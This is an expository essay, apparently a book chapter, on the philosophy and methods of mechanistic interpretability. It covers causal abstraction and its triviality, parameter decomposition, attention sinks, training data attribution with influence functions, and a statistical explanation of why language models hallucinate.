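The variables of an algorithm rarely line up with separate units in a trained network. When Geiger and others trained a network on this pair-comparison task, they could not find any grouping of units that fitted the algorithm. They succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each new coordinate mixed several units. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by training them to score well on interchange interventions. Researchers have used it to study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, determines whether a price lies between two numbers. *Arithmetic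 in the Wild* (2026) applies causal abstraction to Llama and concludes that the model reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, by ordinary base-10 addition.

Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted *translation* of the network, meaning a reversible redescription of its variables. Whether a network implements an algorithm can then depend on which translations we permit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one gate reads all four items and gives the final answer in a single step. Another gate checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its output. No gate compares the second pair separately. Yet the two gates agree exactly when the second pair matches, so we can translate "the second pair matches" as "the gates agree". Under that translation, the circuit implements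 the step-by-step algorithm.

This is a version of an old problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can map physical states to computational ones however we like, claims about what a system computes become trivial. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The circuit suggests that this requirement may not be enough if we can also choose what counts as a part.

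### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that predicts new data well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. A network can generalise only by learning some of the regularities in its training data. Researchers can therefore aim to extract the resulting computations rather than settle for a plausible story.

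On this view, an explanation can be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer.

By this standard, "count, then test" is more faithful to the small network than "test whether the inputs differ". A count of 0, 1 or 2 determines both hidden activations, but matching inputs can produce activations of either 0 and 0 or 2 and 1. A complete trace of each run would be even more faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a trace is always available, but they think it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They say that how much precision to give up for brevity depends on what people want the explanation for.

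They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, and they defend their view with a version of Putnam's argument that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so much without being roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it would also be a miracle if a network generalised well without capturing real structure, or if a researcher's explanation predicted every layer's activations without matching the network's own computation. This is a fair reason to expect that there is an explanation to find, but a much weaker reason to expect only one, because two different explanations could both predict well.

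### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the translation can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
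- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern in a layer, a complicated enough function can map each pattern to the values the algorithm would have had for that input. After an intervention, the function can also select activations that produce the output the algorithm would give.

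The small network does not meet the assumption about information, because (0,1) and (1,0) give the same hidden activations. This is why one XOR algorithm could not fit its hidden layer under any map. Large networks probably lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely lose no information when their weights are first set at random.

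They also trained flexible maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. On the task of comparing pairs, a small network with random, untrained weights scored over 80%. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, untrained models of every size scored 100% although they could not do the task, so the maps must have supplied the algorithm.

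Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model learned the task, which makes them look more trustworthy. But if we allow only linear maps, we will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, as some small networks do. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a large pretrained language model, though this may be partly because of where people have looked.

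### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a rotation can make an idle unit seem important. Suppose we add a unit g to the small network, where g copies the first input and feeds into nothing. The runs on (0,1) and (1,0) have the same h1 and h2 and differ only in g. Copying either h1 or g from one run to the other doesn't change the output.

If we now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, we can swap h1 + g and leave h1 − g alone. The base input (0,1) gives h1 − g = 1, and the source input (1,0) gives h1 + g = 2. Solving for h1 gives (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5, so the output rises from 1 to 1.5. The swap has turned a difference in g, which affects nothing, into a change in h1, which was the same in both runs. As a result, the network seems to respond to *which* input is on.

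In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real models. A parasite feature links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia 1B, they found a feature for an absurd grammar rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones.

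They found another feature for a rule that a researcher might well propose, carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping this feature between sums in Llama 3.1 8B changed the tens digit as the algorithm requires. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained the feature, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that a backup mechanism could have hidden some of the damage. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, as we would expect if the two were unrelated.

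Some researchers worry less about such cases. In an earlier dispute about swaps that exploit otherwise disconnected directions, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using these directions isn't wrong in itself. Using them is fine if the aim is to control the output, and anyone who knows about the rotated coordinate can use it to push the small network's output up to 1.5. But it would be false to say that the unmodified run on (1,0) gave 1 because of g.

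### Many explanations of one XOR network

The results so far concern maps that are too flexible, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many explanations of one network even with maps that assign each variable its own units. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations built from logic gates such as "and" and "or".

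They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and asked which logic gates the units in each circuit could represent. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

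Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The number of explanations fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Spare capacity also exists outside toy tasks. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

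Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a method of simplification but cite different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. This probably overstates the conflict, because both explanations can be true. Counting and comparing are different algorithms, but both accurately describe the small network. Similarly, when one layer passes a value on to the next, the value can be correctly located in either layer.

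A circuit that can produce the behaviour is also not necessarily the one that does so in the intact network. In the small network with a backup, h1 and h2 compute XOR after we remove b, and b and h2 compute it after we remove h1. Both pairs count as perfect circuits, but only h1 supplies the sum in the intact network. Checking the intact network's activations would therefore eliminate some candidates, but probably not tens of thousands, because the gates that Méloux and colleagues assigned to each unit already had to be consistent with its activations.

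Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar redundancy in pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. A two-step question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", with "Simba" as the intermediate step. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone, the models switched to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset on this and other questions. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Of the questions where replacing all 12 activations changed it, this was true of 3 out of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 out of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 out of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

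This happened more often when the model was less confident, and the neurons' effects were nearly additive. Together, these findings suggest a fairly harmless reading. If many neurons each contribute a little to an answer and the margin is narrow, several different groups will each be enough to change the result. The groups are then partial causes of the same kind, so they don't support competing accounts of the algorithm.

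### Choosing between the explanations that fit

We may not need a single explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which involve different quantities but give the same predictions. If we only want to predict and control a network, several explanations may do equally well. This is reasonable when they agree on every case we care about, but explanations that have agreed on every test so far may still disagree on the next input.

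Simplicity is another way to choose between explanations. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, it did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an account that differs in other ways. Geiger and colleagues defend simplicity by citing evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, so a simple algorithm may be more likely to be the one that training produced. This defence applies to networks that generalise, but not to those that have memorised their answers or have random weights.

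The most promising test of an explanation is whether it holds for inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it failed. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

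Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality theorem and keep their broad definition of implementation. On their view, a network may implement a great many algorithms in this sense, because each map gives perfect control in principle, but few of these facts explain much. A good explanation also has to predict what the network will do in new cases, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with that. This response seems right, but it means that saying a network implements an algorithm no longer explains anything by itself, and most of the evidence has to concern the map.

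Some work tries to make the choice of map less arbitrary. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes to a network's representation leave an abstraction intact. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an existing algorithm can recover a high-level model without anyone proposing one first. *Position* (2026) argues, more modestly, that researchers should state their assumptions, including the assumption that the match between network and algorithm survives intervention.

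New inputs can also distinguish between the explanations of the small network. As long as each input is 0 or 1, counting and comparing describe the same computation at two levels. If we allow fractions and treat the count as a sum, their predictions can differ. On (0.5, 0.5), "test whether the inputs differ" predicts 0 because the inputs are equal, while "count, then test for one" predicts 1 because they sum to 1. The network computes h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and outputs 1, as the second explanation predicts.

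Counting does better in that comparison but fails on (0.5, 0), where the sum is not 1 but the network outputs 0.5. The network is better described as measuring how close the sum s is to 1, since y = 1 − |s − 1| whenever s is at least 0. All three algorithms give the same answers on the four original inputs, but only this one also predicts the network's outputs for inputs between them.

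## Explaining a network by its weights and architecture

The formula y = 1 − |s − 1| can be derived from the small network's weights without running it. When the sum s is between 0 and 1, the second hidden unit is off and the output is s. When s is above 1, both units are on and the output is s − 2 × (s − 1), or 2 − s. These two cases cover every input whose sum is at least 0, tested or not, while a trace of the run on (1,0), like an attribution graph, covers only one input.

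Some researchers hope to explain much larger networks in this general way. Such an explanation includes no particular input, so to explain a particular output we also have to say what the input was.

### Parts, activities and organisation

The new mechanists, philosophers who work mostly on biology and neuroscience, have an account of such explanations. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies it to neural networks. A mechanism has parts that bring about changes, called activities, and its organisation determines how the parts and activities together produce the behaviour. It also has starting and finishing conditions. An image classifier, for example, starts with its weights in place and an image as input. Its filters and layers then transform the image step by step, and the process finishes when the network has given each label a probability.

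In the small network, the parts are the units, and the activities are adding up inputs and replacing negative totals with 0. The organisation consists of the connections and their weights. If we swap the two output weights, so that y = −2 × h1 + h2, the hidden units and their activities stay the same, but the four outputs become 0, −2, −2 and −3.

A mechanism therefore includes both events and structure. Its activities happen at particular steps of a run, while its parts and their organisation persist across runs. Rabiza compares a mechanistic explanation to a "causal narrative" about parts acting on one another, which describes a single run well. But on input (1,0) the second hidden unit only stays at 0, and we need to know what it does on (1,1) to understand why the network has it.

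To discover a mechanism, researchers break the behaviour into simpler operations and look for the part that performs each one. In a neural network, these parts are often not single neurons, as with attribution graphs.

### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the most complete explanations of a trained network at the time. The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

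Nanda and colleagues found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. The first weights turn each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the angle for a is w × a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
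3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up these cosines for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several frequencies because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one at a single frequency. For 100 + 20, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 15 scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer, 7, scores 5.

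Some of the evidence comes directly from the weights. Those connecting the 512 neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. What remains without them is less than 0.55% of the size of the original weights. The neurons' activations also fit the account, since the sine or cosine of w(a + b) explains between 93% and 98% of their variation along each of the ten patterns.

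Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by changing the network's calculations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network considerably worse, while removing everything except those five cut its prediction error by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

They describe the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, which slightly overstates what they showed. They inferred the multiplication in step 2 partly by fitting curves to the neurons' activations, and 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit a single frequency closely. They also had the advantage of being able to check every possible input.

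### One task, several algorithms

In later work summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm above the "clock" and found that other networks learn a different one, which they called the "pizza". Some networks contain several algorithms in parallel. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention can learn modular addition without these trigonometric identities.

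The original explanation was still correct about the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and they found broadly similar results with other prime numbers and other numbers of layers. But "networks add by using the clock" is false as a general claim. An explanation from weights covers every input to one network, but extending it to other networks that do the same task requires further evidence.

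A more abstract description may cover more networks. Millière and Buckner observe that the trigonometry implements the simpler idea of representing numbers as rotations and combining them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined whether separately trained networks learn the same solutions, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one description for them all. Two networks can differ at one level of detail and match at a coarser one, as with counting and comparing in the small network.

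### Splitting weights into parts

Nanda and colleagues found the parts of their network by hand. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such parts automatically by splitting up a network's weights rather than its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

The most developed version is in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

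W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece detects one pattern of activations, v, and produces another, u, in response. In the small network, we could split the output weights (1, −2) into the pieces (1, 0) and (0, −2). The network needs the first piece for every input except (0,0), but needs the second only for (1,1).

A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is at each point in a text. Training then adjusts the pieces and these estimates to meet four aims:

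- The pieces should add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible should be important for any one input.
- Removing or weakening the unimportant pieces, *in any combination*, should leave the output almost unchanged.
- Each piece should be simple, which partly means that few inputs should need it.

The third aim is the strictest. Suppose we add two more pieces, (5, 0) and (−5, 0), to the small network's output weights. They cancel out, so the weights stay the same and removing both pieces has no effect, but removing only one changes the output on (1,0) by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test the removal of random combinations of pieces, and also search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

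This requirement is meant to let us combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network. Without it, we could invent a separate piece for every input, designed to give the right output on that input alone. Together, these pieces would form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. If the requirement holds, we can add the pieces that explain one input to those that explain another, and the combined pieces will still give the right output on both.

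### What the method has recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. Many pieces had recognisable roles, and those in the attention layers often spanned several heads. For example, the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v", and removing two pieces that promoted this bracket lowered the probability to 0.046.

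The account is far from complete. When the researchers kept only the pieces that their method classified as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The method also fell short of its third aim. The researchers found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output moderately after a short search, and drastically after a search 16 times as long. They don't think complete robustness is necessary, or always desirable, but they aren't sure how much is needed before explanations of single inputs can be safely combined.

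The pieces alone also don't show how they interact. For that, Bushnaq and colleagues still draw attribution graphs for particular prompts, and they acknowledge that these graphs don't describe the full computation. Their results are therefore closer to a list of parts than to an explanation that holds for every input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a scalable form of parameter decomposition that relates the weights to activations.

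### Estimating behaviour without running the network

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, instead want to work out from a network's weights how it behaves on average, without running it on a sample of inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this as deduction rather than induction. If a network gives the same output on a hundred inputs, that is evidence that it will do so on others, but it doesn't show why.

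We can try this on the small network. Suppose each input is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average sum is 1, and if we pass only that average through the network, we get h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and an output of 1. This is too high because the sum varies, and the output is lower when the sum is above or below 1. If we also track the sum's variance and treat the sum as normally distributed, we get 0.675, which is close to the exact average output of 2/3.

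ARC applies a more refined version of this method to larger networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for feedforward networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), stresses that the estimates are for one particular network's weights, not an average over many networks.

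However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. Trained networks are much harder to explain, as ARC's *AlgZoo* shows with a collection of models that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One 10-parameter model takes two numbers and picks the smaller. From its weights, ARC calculated that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to its measured error rate. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. For a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC identified what several units do but could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy well.

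The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. The regularity of the task probably helped Nanda and colleagues. ARC also has a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for how often the network succeeds, including the effect of every approximation.

ARC doesn't require the explanation to be understandable to people. It might be as long as the network itself and usable only by an algorithm. Such an explanation would be valuable for predicting failures too rare to find by sampling. For example, if three independent conditions each hold one time in a million, all three hold together only one time in 10¹⁸. But an explanation that nobody can follow would not help a person who asks *why* the network fails.

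### Attention sinks

All of these methods start with a network's weights, but some features of a network may depend on its architecture. In many language models, for example, a large share of attention goes to the first token of a text, even when that token is irrelevant to what follows. This pattern is called an attention sink.

An attention head gives each available token a score and converts the scores into attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each token. (These are activations, unlike the weights that training fixes.) The usual conversion is the softmax function:

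aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

The attention weights add up to 1, so one token can get more only if others get less, much as with the grades in Garfinkel's class. If no token is relevant, the head can't reduce its total attention, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. But it can attend to a token that contributes very little. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token is often that token.

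Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training models with different forms of attention. Some used a sigmoid function, which gives each token an attention weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other tokens, so all the weights can be near 0. The models had about 60 million parameters, not counting those that handle the vocabulary. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

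| Form of attention | Weights add up to 1? | Heads with a sink | Prediction error (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

In the third model, the sinks returned when Gu and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid attention weights to add up to 1. This suggests that the shape of the softmax function is not responsible, because switching to a sigmoid would then have removed the sinks whether or not the weights added up to 1. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to a sigmoid without rescaling reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46%, with a slightly higher prediction error.

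*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) provides theoretical support for the same conclusion. It proves that a model with softmax attention must form a strong sink to do well on a task where it should respond only at a trigger, and shows that a model with ReLU attention can do the task without one.

### Keeping softmax and adding a gate

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the attention sink while keeping softmax. They added gates that multiply a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token. A head can then contribute almost nothing, even though its attention weights still add up to 1. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that use all their parameters for each token, and 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs.

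For the larger models, they compared several kinds of gate by the average share of attention that went to the first token:

| Gate | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gates for each number in a head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Gates that ignore the current input | 36.4% |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

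The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gates, which could close in response to the current token. This fits the idea that heads use the sink to contribute nothing, which *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also defends. The requirement that attention weights add up to 1 therefore explains the sink only in combination with the lack of any other way for a head to contribute nothing.

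Another solution is to add a constant, exp(b), to the bottom of the softmax formula, so that some attention can go to a token that doesn't exist. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as using ordinary softmax and then multiplying the result by a gate. If Z is the original sum, the gate is

Z / (Z + exp(b)),

which is close to 0 when every score is low compared with b.

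However, a gate doesn't always remove the sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) studied models with 124 million parameters. Adding a constant reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5%, but models with only a gate kept their sinks, and in one of them the sink was as large as without a gate. These results are compatible with those of Qiu and colleagues, whose models were much larger. A gate makes the sink unnecessary, but when the gate is closed, it makes no difference where the head directs its attention, so training does little to move that attention away from the first token.

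### What retraining can show

A network's architecture, in particular the way attention works, explains why a sink forms at all, but we also have to cite the training data to explain why the sink is on the first token rather than the second. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token.

Softmax doesn't guarantee a sink either, since none appeared with too little training data or with a very strong penalty on large weights. Experiments like these show that, given a certain kind of training, an outcome depends on the architecture.

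Retraining with a different attention function also produces a network in which almost every weight has a different value, whereas activation patching changes none of the weights. Some of the difference in results may also be due to chance, because training starts from random weights. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 18.18% to 0.44%, but it might explain the small difference in prediction error between 3.73 and 3.70.

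Removing a component from a trained network can therefore have a very different effect from training without it. Gu and colleagues gave some models an extra learned token or a similar component, which took over the role of the sink. These models predicted text about as well as models trained without the component, but removing it after training made them much worse because the rest of the network had come to rely on it.

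For the same reason, retraining can't fully explain a single run. Suppose a head gives the first token 83% of its attention on a certain prompt. Softmax explains why the attention weights added up to 1, since no input could have changed that. But they would also have added up to 1 if the head had spread its attention evenly. To explain why so much went to the first token, we need the scores from that run and the trained weights that produced them.

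## Explaining a network by its training

Training produced the weights that send so much attention to the first token, and we can explain this attention by citing the training instead of the weights. Dretske's term "structuring cause" covers both training and weights, but only an explanation that cites the weights is structural. An explanation that cites training is event-causal, even though the training events happened before the run and affect it only through the weights.

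### The history of one weight

Suppose engineers fix every number in the small network except w, the weight from the second hidden unit to the output, and start w at 0. They train the network on the four rows of the XOR table, adjusting w a little at a time to reduce the squared error. Only the row (1,1) affects w. For that row, the output is 2 + w and the target is 0, so training moves w to −2. Without that row, w would stay at 0 and the network would output the number of inputs equal to 1.

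By Lewis's test, the training example (1,1) is therefore part of the causal history of the network's output of 0 on (1,1), but not of its output of 1 on (1,0), where w has no effect.

### The screening-off objection

Once we know a network's weights and its input, we learn nothing more about the output by finding out how training produced the weights. One might conclude that training explains why the network is built as it is, but not why it gives a particular output.

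Philosophers call this relation screening off. In the definition that David Papineau uses, W screens off a correlation between X and Y if the two are correlated, but

Prob(X and Y | W) = Prob(X | W) × Prob(Y | W).

Here X could be whether the training data included (1,1), Y the output on (1,1), and W the trained weight.

The weights screen off the training, but it doesn't follow that training fails to explain the output, because any complete intermediate step screens off what came before it. Once h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, for example, the output is 1 whether the input was (0,1) or (1,0), yet nobody infers that the input fails to explain the output. Screening off shows only that training affects the output through the weights.

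Dretske answers that history explains why the trigger has this effect and not another. This is correct when the network is compared with one that a different history would have produced, but it doesn't explain why two runs of the same network differ, because both runs have the same history.

Ludwig also objects that a state's function comes too late to explain why the state causes a movement. For Dretske, an internal state acquires its function when learning recruits it to cause some movement because of what it indicates, so by the time the state has the function, it already causes the movement. Similarly, the weight w doesn't have the job of cancelling the count until training has set it to −2, so that job can't explain its value. The weight is −2 because each step towards −2 reduced the error.

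Training can also explain why separately trained networks behave alike, which one network's weights cannot. If engineers train the same architecture a hundred times from different random starting points, they will usually get a hundred different sets of weights. If all hundred networks make the same mistake, each network's weights explain its own mistake, but we need the shared training data to explain why they all make it.

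### Estimating the influence of an example

Training data attribution tries to identify which examples an output depended on. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as estimating how removing or reweighting a training example would change a model's output. The direct method is to retrain without the example, but doing this for every example would mean training a large model millions of times or more.

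Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output we want to explain, and L is the error. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the error on z would change if we slightly changed each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts the gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if we trained without z. The remaining factor converts that movement into a change in the error on z′. A positive score means that leaving out z would increase this error.

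We can check the method on w. Suppose (1,1) appears four times in the training data, once with the wrong target of 1. Training settles on w = −1.75, and the output on (1,1) is 0.25. At that point the gradient for the wrong example is −1.5 and the curvature is 2. Removing the wrong example, which is one of the four, should therefore change w by about ¼ × (−1.5 / 2), or −0.19, which lowers the output to 0.06. Retraining without it gives w = −2 and an output of 0, so the estimated change is three-quarters of the actual change.

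The method does much worse if (1,1) appears only once, with the right target. The error on it and the gradient of that error are then both 0, so the formula gives it no influence, although leaving it out would change the output from 0 to 2. The formula estimates the effect of counting an example slightly less, and doing that to (1,1) would still leave w at −2. If (1,1) appears twice, even retraining without one copy changes nothing, because the other copy is enough to keep w at −2.

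*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several such problems. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of neural networks. Removing single examples can miss the effect of a group, and the result of retraining also depends on chance.

### Checking the estimates

Researchers can check an attribution method by removing the training examples it ranks as most influential and retraining the model from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this as the true measure of influence and uses it to validate a score that takes less computation. Other researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and compare their outputs with the method's predictions. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies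 have found that influence estimates for language models can be a weak match for the real effects of changing the data.

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining differently. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without any sentence that had a certain property. One property was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". For models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing these sentences cut accuracy at choosing the correct form from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The ability therefore depended on the removed sentences. They then asked whether influence functions would find those sentences.

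For each test item that only the full model got right, they looked at the ten training sentences that most favoured the right answer over the wrong one. With the best of three versions of the method, up to 86% of these sentences had the relevant property for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". A simple keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. For facts such as which city is the capital of Poland, the best score was 35%, and many of the other highly ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

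A sentence that mentions only Warsaw may still have affected the answer, so these low scores don't prove that the method failed. To find out, we would have to remove those sentences too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of grammar by William Dai and others, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

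Facts were also harder to isolate. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences in Wikipedia that supported facts, the model failed to learn 261 facts it would otherwise have learned, but it learned others instead. For example, once "Warsaw" was no longer a competing answer, the model could give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. All these results come from small models, each trained only once.

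*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain what a model learned, since the examples that have influenced it most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

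### Why language models state falsehoods

Some explanations cite a statistical feature of the training data as a whole. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives such an explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. It begins with base models, which have only learned to predict text, and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

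Their main step is to compare producing a true statement with recognising one. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the source of the training text and half random errors. Count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is how often the model produces an error, err_iiv is how often this test misjudges a statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the source.

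Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the test rejects every date, including the right one, and so misclassifies half the mixture. With δ at 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

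A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows for this, because such a model has a δ of 1 if the source always gives a date. But training a model to predict text pushes δ towards 0, so Kalai and colleagues expect base models to make errors.

How many errors they make depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had addressed this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once indicate how many other facts the model never saw. They aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised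 them.

The 2025 version of the bound also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, and it subtracts some corrections. In the birthday example, with δ at 0, these corrections reduce the 20% to about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns agree with the predicted relationship.

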